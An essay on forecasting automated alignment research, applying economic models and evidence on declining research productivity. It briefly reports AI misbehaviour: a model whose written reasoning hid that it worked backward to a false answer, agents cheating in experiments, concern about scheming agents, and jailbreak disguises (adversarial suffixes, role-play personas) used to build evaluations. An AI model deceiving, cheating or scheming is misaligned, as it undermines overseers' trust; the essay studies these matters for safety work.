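# What evidence on slowing scientific productivity implies for forecasts of automated alignment research

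## What automated alignment research is and why slowing science bears on it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as intended and checking whether they do. In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of the steps. These agents are language models that use tools to write and run code and search the literature, and they can work for hours without a person's help. Gradually handing alignment research over to them is now a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, and Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, are both building agents that could do the work.

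Economists and others who study science have gathered evidence that research in many fields yields less per researcher than it used to. Critics dispute that evidence, and most of it comes from fields much older than alignment. It is still relevant because it records what happens when a society keeps adding researchers to a problem, and automation roughly amounts to adding very large numbers of researchers cheaply.

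The speed of alignment research matters because other work is speeding up too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argued that AI labour could massively accelerate capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. If making those systems safe still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time, unless the safety problem turns out to be small or developers hold back. So doubling the pace of alignment research might not be enough, though it would be a large improvement in most sciences.

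### What alignment researchers do

The most familiar kind of alignment research uses training to correct a model's faults, such as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's belief even when the user is wrong. One published remedy has the model write answers that are not sycophantic and then trains it on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for remedies, and by Anthropic's account 98% of the agents' proposals against sycophancy used this technique. The agents refined it by steering the model's internal activity away from sycophantic patterns as it wrote, which produced cleaner training examples. Such a remedy also has to preserve the model's other abilities, since safety training can make a model refuse requests it should answer.

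Checking whether a remedy worked requires an evaluation, a test of how often or how badly a model shows the fault. For example, the open-source tool Petri simulates conversations of several turns that press a model to misbehave. Building a good evaluation is itself research. To measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), Yueh-Han and colleagues disguised harmful requests by adding adversarial text at the end, using a role-play persona, or rewording them. A model that had only learned to spot the role-play would do badly on the other two. They also gave a method no credit unless it improved results on every benchmark.

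Other researchers study a model's internals. Carlsmith gives the example of 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues on circuits, the groups of interacting components that produce a particular behaviour. In one case, a model internally worked backward to arrive at a false answer, but the chain of reasoning it wrote out did not reflect this. The researchers then intervened on the components they had identified to confirm that these caused the behaviour.

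Alignment research also includes theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than sustaining one, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate was mostly theoretical at first, but researchers can now test it by having one AI argue for the true answer and another for a false one, then checking which answer an uninformed judge chooses.

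Carlsmith distinguishes work that experiments or proofs can check from "conceptual" work, which people can only think and argue about. Some people in the field think conceptual work is nearly all that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will require more conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that a first AI able to match the best human alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances, only a great deal more of the experimental work already under way. If that guess is wrong, automation could stall on conceptual work, which is the hardest part of the field to judge.

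Even experimental alignment research has a problem that most sciences don't. People most want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, and nobody can safely test this directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explains that researchers must therefore use proxies, or measurable stand-ins. These include honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what a good score on a proxy implies about how the powerful system would behave. Capabilities research has less of this problem because its benchmarks usually measure something close to what developers want.

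### Degrees of automation

"AI doing the research" can mean several things. The most modest is assistance, in which a researcher owns the project, gives the AI parts of it, such as a bug to fix or a script to write, and reviews the results.

An agent that runs a whole project does much more. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave agents a research problem, some baseline methods and a remote server that scored each attempt. The agents proposed hypotheses, trained models, analysed the data and shared findings on a forum. Nobody prescribed a workflow, which in preliminary trials had often made the agents perform worse, but people chose the problem and built the scoring system.

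Letting AI choose the direction of research is a further step. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that they are not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). The agents then help gather evidence that each new generation of AI is safe, and take on more of the research as they improve. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, developers give them primary responsibility for it. Early on, people set the targets and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Later, agents devise new lines of research and new ways to measure success, while people give broad direction and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

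People can hand over the direction of research and still supervise it. Carlsmith distinguishes an "alignment MVP" from "hand-off". An alignment MVP (minimum viable product), a term that goes back to Jan Leike, is AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Hand-off is when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. People could let an automated process run, evaluate its work as it appeared, and step in only when they found a problem. Their supervision would then not slow the research directly, but they might not be able to evaluate the work well enough.

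Laboratories will automate some tasks more than others, so it helps to grade tasks one at a time. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades more than sixty tasks at AI companies on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs most of the work and reviews all of it. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

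At the end of 2026, agents can finish many well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and some that would take days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) reported would be able to set its own research questions. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures effort, though, and an agent's day may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

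OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November, and EconoTimes reported its main estimates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Success rates also differed by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

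Two other findings suggest how much of the work people still do. In OpenAI's September count, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of its agents' output. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models named in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

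### The research cycle

AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They said that implementing experiments took longer than coming up with hypotheses. For alignment, we can usefully divide this loop into four steps: find an idea, run the experiment, get the data or model the experiment needs, and check the result.

Work on sycophancy involves all of these steps. A researcher has the idea of training a model on its own better answers. The experiment takes processors, time, a sycophantic model that the researcher is allowed to retrain, and questions for training and testing it. Someone must also check that the model has become more truthful in general and has not just learned to pass one test. The steps don't follow a strict order, and after a failed check the researcher usually goes back to look for another idea.

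Dividing research into steps like this is useful because AI will not speed up every step equally. A bottleneck is a step that holds back the whole project, however much the other steps improve. Suppose that checking takes half of a project's time and AI does not make it any faster. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly expects that in its own laboratories the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

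### Two opposite readings of the slowdown

If each additional researcher brings less progress than the one before, perhaps because the easier discoveries are gone, then a company that starts ten thousand research agents will also get less from each one it adds. Forecasts of a great acceleration would then rest on the mistaken assumption that ten times as many researchers make ten times as many discoveries. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a further reason for caution in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Agents that are excellent at some of the tasks may therefore add little to the field's overall progress.

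The same slowdown can also be an argument for automation. If each researcher achieves less, steady progress takes ever more researchers. People are expensive and slow to train, while agents are cheap to copy. Yueh-Han and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. In alignment, the shortage of people may already be the main problem. Wen and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them", so that time spent on well-specified problems is taken from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement. Agents could take over the well-specified problems, and thousands working in parallel could, in principle, do months of human research in hours.

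This hopeful reading fails if the field is short of something other than researchers. Wen and colleagues themselves think the key bottleneck is shifting to the design of evaluations that agents can work against. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) places the bottleneck at turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and in March did not expect AI to replace human judgement on those tasks within 18 months. If Africa is right, cheap agents would make a few senior people with good taste more valuable, and the field would have to wait for them. There is some newer evidence against this view. In experiments by Yueh-Han and colleagues, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people had picked the benchmarks, so the experiments tested the choice of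 method and did not test whether agents can choose the problem.

It is also unclear how far the record of older sciences applies to alignment research. Alignment is a young field and may have many easy discoveries left. Its experiments run at computer speed on models whose internal parts researchers can all inspect, which Carlsmith counts as an unusual advantage over biology or physics. But older sciences have mostly been able to correct their mistakes later. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overconfident conclusion that a system is safe could lead to its release before anyone catches the error.

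The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Research effort is the amount of research input, and research productivity is the progress made per unit of effort, so progress equals effort times productivity. If agents multiplied effort by 100 while productivity fell to a tenth, progress would still be ten times as fast, but if they multiplied effort by only 10, the same fall would leave the rate of progress unchanged. The effect of agents on progress therefore depends largely on how steeply productivity falls as effort grows, and on whether 100 times as many agents provide 100 times the effort when they can do only some of the steps in research.

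## A model of how research effort becomes progress

Research productivity can fall for two reasons. Researchers who start at the same time may duplicate one another's work, and a field that has made its easy discoveries may have only hard ones left. It helps to treat these separately because adding many agents at once would cause duplication immediately, whereas the easy discoveries run out only as the field advances.

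Economists do this with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and from what the field already knows:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

Here A is the level of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, R is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress, and λ (lambda) describes the loss from working in parallel. The economist Charles Jones, in *Growth and Ideas* (2004), a survey of growth theory, sets out this equation, and several recent models of AI research start from a version of it. (Benjamin Jones, whose model of AI in research came up earlier, is a different economist.)

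### The terms of the equation

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures R by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less talented researchers earn less, so they count for less. For AI labour, R has to mean the amount of useful work instead. If an agent at $4 an hour did the same work as a person at $150, dividing by the human wage would count the agent as about a thirty-seventh of a researcher.

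If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of new ideas at any given level of knowledge. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times the effort to double the rate. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1, check their results with 3/4, and report that there is no consensus on its value. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. They also warn that often no available measure of input explains a field's progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. So any value of λ for alignment research is a guess. But Bloom and colleagues point out that λ might be lower in the short run, since doubling a field within a year probably causes more duplication than doubling it gradually. Agents would arrive abruptly, so the lower short-run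 value is probably the one to use.

The exponent φ combines two opposite effects. Earlier discoveries can make researchers more productive, which economists call "standing on shoulders", but they can also use up the obvious ideas, which is called "fishing out". When φ is positive, the first effect is stronger, so each researcher adds more knowledge per year as the field advances. Percentage growth can still get harder. If φ is 0.5, doubling A raises each researcher's yearly addition by 41% but lowers A's percentage growth rate by 29%. Economists who say that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean that percentage growth is getting harder, which requires only that φ is below 1. Many papers write 1 − φ as β (beta).

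Of the model's terms, A is the most awkward to apply to alignment. Crop yields and chip density have natural units, but it is hard to say what it would mean for knowledge of alignment to grow by 3% a year. Even in fields with better data, as Erdil and colleagues note, it may be unclear whether A should be measured by performance, its logarithm or its exponential, and the choice changes φ. Conclusions about alignment that depend on φ are therefore shaky, though some of the most useful conclusions do not depend on it.

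### Constant and declining research productivity

Dividing progress by A gives percentage growth, and dividing again by R gives research productivity, which equals θ · A^(φ−1) · R^(λ−1). In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ and λ are both 1, so productivity is the constant θ. A fixed number of researchers then produces exponential growth at a constant rate indefinitely, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate.

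Charles Jones (1995) argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that this prediction does not fit the record of industrialised economies, where research effort grew enormously but growth rates did not. In his modified version, φ is below 1. Constant effort then produces ever slower percentage growth, and steady growth requires effort that keeps growing. If effort grows at rate n, the growth rate of knowledge eventually settles at λn/(1 − φ).

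*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equation, with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, to estimate how a boom in AI researchers would affect technology as a whole. With those values, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of only 1.25% a year. Each time technology doubles, research effort must be about nine times as large to sustain the same growth rate.

Suppose a company permanently adds ten thousand agents to a field. In Romer's model, the field's growth rate rises permanently. In Jones's model, the growth rate jumps and then falls back, although the field stays ahead of where it would have been without the added agents. The declines in research productivity that economists have measured in many industries favour Jones's model, so the rest of this section assumes φ is below 1 unless otherwise noted.

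### How much time extra effort saves

It may seem that if discoveries keep getting harder, this will eat up much of the benefit of adding agents. For a fixed goal, it doesn't. Suppose that effort stays constant at R and the field has to raise its knowledge from A₀ to A₁. Rearranging the equation and adding up the time gives

T = [1 / (θ · R^λ)] × ∫ A^(−φ) dA, taken from A₀ to A₁

The integral depends on φ and the goal but not on R. If effort is multiplied by k, only the part in square brackets changes, and the field reaches its goal k^λ times sooner. With ten times the effort, that is 3.2 times sooner if λ = 0.5 and 5.6 times sooner if λ = 0.75. Hard discoveries on the way to the goal lengthen the time in the same proportion at both levels of effort. The argument would work with any function of A in place of A^φ, so it doesn't matter here that alignment knowledge has no agreed unit.

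If research productivity has fallen because the easy discoveries are gone, the remaining work will take longer with or without AI, but AI can still speed it up by the same factor. Duplicated work, which lowers λ, is a bigger problem for automation because it directly reduces what each extra agent adds.

The calculation is different if effort was already going to grow, say at a continuously compounded rate n. Multiplying effort by k today raises it to the level it would otherwise have reached in ln(k)/n years. Effort then follows its old schedule ln(k)/n years early, but the field lacks the research it would have done during those years. The increase therefore saves less than ln(k)/n years, however distant the goal.

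The algebra confirms this. Reaching a given goal takes a fixed total of R^λ, summed over time. If the field would need T years without the extra effort and T′ years with it, then

e^(λnT′) − 1 = (e^(λnT) − 1) / k^λ

and it follows that T − T′ is always less than ln(k)/n. Neither λ nor φ affects this limit, though a low λ makes the field slower to approach it.

The faster alignment research would have grown without agents, the fewer years a one-off multiplication of effort can save. If the field was growing by 25% a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), a tenfold increase in effort saves at most about 9 years. With λ = 0.5, a goal 4 years away then arrives 2.5 years early, and one 20 years away arrives 8 years early. At 4.3% a year, the average growth in US research effort since the 1930s according to Bloom and colleagues, the limit is about 54 years. It is much lower at the leading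 AI laboratories, where Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff multiplies by about 2.4 each year. At that pace a tenfold increase saves at most 2.7 years, though nobody expects such rapid hiring to last for decades.

The limit does not apply if agents also make effort grow faster from year to year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines more hardware with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Once AI researchers match human ones, little more than a year of such growth would be enough to run 18 times as many at the same cost. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on computer chips had risen by the same factor since 1971. If effort rose tenfold every year and λ stayed at 0.5, a field could reach a goal in under 3 years instead of the 20 it would take at constant effort.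 *From AGI to ASI* concludes that the growing difficulty of research is "perhaps only a minor friction".

I would put more weight on the objection in Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

The usual equation sets no limit on how fast a field can advance, given enough researchers. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat. At any moment, then, a field can use only so many researchers productively. That number rises as people develop better ways to divide and coordinate work, such as software that manages teams of agents.

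Agents can start with identical context and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with agents could raise the ceiling a great deal, though only once. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The form of the equation matters as much as the value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Then going from 100 researchers to 1,000 raises the growth rate by half, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only a third. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly duplicate work. The experiment would be fairly cheap,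 and we would learn more from it about very large teams than we can from the history of human research.

### When progress multiplies the researchers

The equation so far takes research effort as given, but in AI software research, progress can increase research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the algorithms' efficiency lets the same processors run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1).

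If φ + λ is above 1, every advance raises the growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. If φ + λ is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI does all the research. With λ = 0.75, for example, growth accelerates if φ is 0.5 and slows down if φ is 0.

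How quickly discoveries get harder matters a great deal here, unlike in the case of a fixed goal. Researchers often write the same condition as λ/(1 − φ) > 1, and Tadepalli collects central estimates of this ratio for software that range from about 0.8 to 4. Trammell would add that the ceiling on useful parallel work must also rise fast enough. Otherwise, the acceleration will be slower or will not last.

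The condition also assumes that AI labour can easily replace the other things research needs, especially computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if it can't, φ alone has to be above 1. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

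Alignment findings do not multiply the AI workforce in the way that more efficient algorithms do. A better remedy for sycophancy, for example, does not let a company run more agents on the same processors. Alignment research has its own equation, with its own θ, φ and λ, and most of the growth in its R comes from capabilities research.

Cunningham and colleagues analyse a similar case, separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Broad abilities can benefit from the feedback loop but don't affect whether it sustains itself. They may also lag behind the narrow ones, since AI might improve quickly at tasks with easily verified results, such as optimising code, and more slowly elsewhere. Much alignment research, especially conceptual work, is hard to verify.

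Alignment and capabilities research aren't entirely separate. If alignment researchers stopped agents from cheating in experiments, the agents would become more useful for all research, including capabilities research. Still, alignment research could speed up a lot and fall behind capabilities research. Suppose both fields get ten times the effort, and λ is 0.75 for capabilities and 0.5 for alignment. Capabilities research would go 5.6 times as fast, and alignment research only 3.2 times. Nobody has measured either value, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal, and developers may not divide the new labour equally.

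### When some steps stay slow

A single number for research effort hides the fact that agents are much better at some steps than at others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a project and the other 20% stays at human speed. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the project goes 4.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that above 5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to half of the remaining work would help more, making the project 5.3 times as fast. So once agents are fairly fast, enabling them to do new tasks matters more than making them faster at the tasks they already do.

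Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to biology, where approval to use protected genomic data can take many months and training an independent scientist takes years. Alignment researchers face fewer such delays, but they still have to wait for training runs and for someone to judge the results.

Some forecasts try to account for the slowest step in how they define their milestones. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years, uses milestones such as a "superhuman coder". A participant in an online debate about the scenario, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, points out that such a system must by definition beat human engineers at every pure research engineering task, including the one that would otherwise hold it back. This is a fair reply about skills, but such a strict definition makes the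 milestone harder to reach, so the disagreement becomes about when AI will reach it. The reply also leaves out delays unrelated to skill, such as the time an experiment takes to run.

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but researchers can often use more of a plentiful input to save a scarce one. Agents might plan experiments more carefully, for example, so that a laboratory needs fewer of them. Economists model this with a constant-elasticity function. Whitfill and Wu use one to combine computing power K and labour L into research effort, which then takes the place of R:

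R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of computing power, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps what labour can achieve. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/K + 1/L). One unit of each input gives an R of 1. If computing power stays at one unit, ten units of labour raise R to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2.

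Tadepalli applies the same idea to tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. If people do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by at most h^(−1/(1−σ)). Suppose people do 20% of the tasks. When σ is close to 0, so that no task can make up for another, the cap is 5, as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.5, the cap is 25. One factor of five comes from people concentrating on the tasks that only they can do, and the other arises because research can proceed with relatively less work on those tasks.

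| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Cap with fixed computing power and equal weights | Cap with 20% of tasks left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 3,125 |

These caps vary so much with σ that calling a step a bottleneck is uninformative without a rough estimate of σ, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI laboratories fall on both sides of 1. Because the caps apply to effort, duplication reduces the gain in progress further. If λ is 0.5, 25 times the effort cuts the time to reach a goal by only a factor of five.

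The caps are not permanent either, because AI may learn to do more of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even with σ below 1 if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough to supply more labour from the same processors. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of AI labour would have to cover more tasks. The task share, productivity and bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model correspond roughly to p, s and σ.

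### Finishing one project sooner or running more at once

Amdahl's law gives how long one project takes, but a laboratory can run many projects at once. Whether running projects in parallel gets around a slow step depends on why the step is slow.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on work that agents can do almost instantly and two on a training run. Agents would cut it to about two weeks, a fivefold speed-up. With enough processors, the laboratory could run a hundred such projects at once, so its output could rise far more than fivefold even though each project would still take about two weeks.

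Now suppose that a senior researcher must spend the last two weeks checking the result. When each project took one senior researcher ten weeks, five of them completed one project every two weeks on average. With agents doing the rest of the work, they can complete five projects every two weeks. Adding more agents doesn't raise that number, and only adds to the results waiting to be checked. In this case, the fivefold limit applies to the laboratory's output as well as to the speed of each project.

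Running more projects also helps less when each one depends on the result of the last. Trammell calls this serial depth, and argues that more computing power allows more streams of experiments at once, but shortening each stream takes technological advances such as faster chips. If a goal requires ten of these ten-week projects in sequence, agents can cut the total from 100 weeks to about 20. Running a thousand projects in parallel cannot cut it further unless they reveal a shorter route. Alignment research includes both parallel and serial work. Agents can test hundreds of remedies for sycophancy at once, but nobody can test whether a remedy works on the next generation of models until that generation exists.

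## Whether each researcher now achieves less

The case for setting φ below 1 rests largely on measurements that Bloom and colleagues circulated in 2017 and published in 2020. They compared research effort with progress in computer chips, crops, medicine, listed companies and the American economy as a whole, and found that effort had grown much faster than progress in nearly every case. Their critics mostly accept this pattern but dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find.

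### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures research output as the percentage growth rate of something a field is trying to improve, such as chip density or bushels of corn per acre. It measures input by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The paper calls the result the effective number of researchers, which differs from a headcount because the spending also covers equipment and materials.

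Charles Jones made this comparison for the whole economy in 1995. Several economists replied that national totals could mislead, because a growing economy also makes more kinds of product. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has as many people working on it as before, and research productivity could be constant for each. Studying narrow fields avoids this problem. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, points out that an ear of corn is more or less the same product as it was fifty years ago, while a telephone is not.

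### Moore's law worked through

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. With continuous compounding, that is growth of 35% a year (ln 2 ÷ 2), which Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers, counting only part of the spending of conglomerates such as IBM. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, a figure they kept in the published version.

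If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity was 35% ÷ 1 = 35% that year and 35% ÷ 18 = 1.9% in 2014. It fell by an average of ln(18) ÷ 43, or about 6.7% a year, over those 43 years. (The paper's figure is 6.8%; the difference is due to rounding.) At that rate, productivity halves roughly every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, as in Romer's model, 18 times the researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and by 2014 chip density would have been doubling about every six weeks.

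Since the growth rate is constant by assumption, the whole measured fall comes from the rise in effort, so its accuracy depends on the count of researchers. A stricter count, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives an 8-fold fall, and the broadest count gives a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the company's growth. The most serious error would be missing early research by firms that have since declined, and Bloom and colleagues included companies such as Fairchild to reduce this risk.

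### The other cases

The table gives the main results from the working paper. The last column is β, which equals 1 − φ and measures how quickly research productivity falls as the field advances.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
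| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybean yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (a rise) | −0.9 |
| Cancer survival, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | – |
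| Heart disease deaths, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Listed firms' sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. The size of the fall in research productivity depends heavily on which research is included. Adding work on herbicides and pesticides reduces the fall for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and for cotton it turns the fall into a rise.

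Crop research has aims besides yield, such as drought resistance, and chip research has aims besides density. If researchers have shifted toward those other aims, the measured fall in productivity is too large. What's New Under the Sun acknowledges this but calculates that, for productivity to have stayed constant, the share of corn research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, and the share of semiconductor research aimed at density from 100% to about 5%. Some shift is likely, but one that large is hard to believe.

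For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease, then divided them by the number of publications or clinical trials on that disease. Between 1985 and 2006, the years saved per cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one for every 100,000 people, though productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Counting all cancer publications instead of trials reduces the fall from 4.8-fold to 1.2-fold, which is almost no change. The number of trials is also a rough measure of effort, because trials may have changed in size or ambition.

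The company data cover publicly traded American firms that report research spending. Sales growth is a crude proxy for ideas, because a firm can grow for many other reasons. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those decades, research productivity fell between 6-fold and 8-fold over three decades, instead of 9-fold. About 12% of the firms in the main sample became more productive at research.

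For the whole economy, research output is measured as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. This growth rate fell by less than half after the 1930s, so most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. The spending figures used to measure effort also include some software, music, books and films.

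Other researchers have found similar declines elsewhere, though not everywhere. What's New Under the Sun describes a replication in which German firms showed about the same decline as American ones and Chinese firms showed a much steeper one. Results for Japanese manufacturing industries were mixed, and in German information services research productivity rose. The review also covers a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu on machine learning, the field closest to alignment. It found that the number of authors working on computer vision had grown about tenfold with no visible acceleration on standard benchmarks, and that language processing showed the same pattern. These results are weaker evidence than the chip data, since authors are not equally productive and an accuracy score cannot keep growing once it nears 100%.

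The β column shows that research productivity can fall fast even when a field is running out of ideas slowly. Chips have the lowest positive β in the table. Each doubling of density required only about 14% more effort than the last, but over more than 21 doublings that compounds to the 18-fold increase. For the American economy, a β of 3.4 means that each doubling of productivity requires more than ten times the effort of the last. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity in chips fell so fast because demand for better chips made it worth adding researchers rapidly. A field where AI agents greatly increase research effort could show the same steep fall while still advancing very quickly.

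### What counts as an idea

The percentage measures all depend on how Bloom and colleagues define ideas, which is that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. An idea that raises corn yields by 1% therefore counts the same whether the starting yield is 60 bushels an acre or 160, although it adds far more corn in the second case. They call this definition convenient and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

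Measuring progress in a different unit can reverse the finding that each researcher now achieves less. Chip density rose about three-million-fold at a constant growth rate between 1971 and 2014, so a year's progress added about three million times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the start. That took 18 times as many effective researchers, so each was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971.

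In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early reader of the working paper accepted that progress was getting harder in percentage terms but asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. What's New Under the Sun illustrates the worry with cooks who each invent one recipe a year. Ten cooks double a stock of 10 recipes in a year but increase a stock of 100 by only 10%, even though each cook still invents recipes at the same rate.

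One reply is that researchers' tools improve along with the economy. In the growth models that Bloom and colleagues tested, a given quantity of real resources (people and equipment) produces a given number of new ideas. As the economy grows, the same number of researchers can get more and better equipment, so they should produce more ideas each year. Under the models' assumptions, the increase is just enough to keep percentage growth constant. This is why Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages rather than prices. Their test is therefore fair to those models, and the models fail it.

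The other reply is that people have come to expect percentage growth from computers and incomes, so it matters if sustaining that growth takes ever more effort. This is reasonable for living standards but applies poorly to alignment. A developer needs a system that is safe enough to release, and nobody has planned on alignment knowledge growing by a fixed percentage a year.

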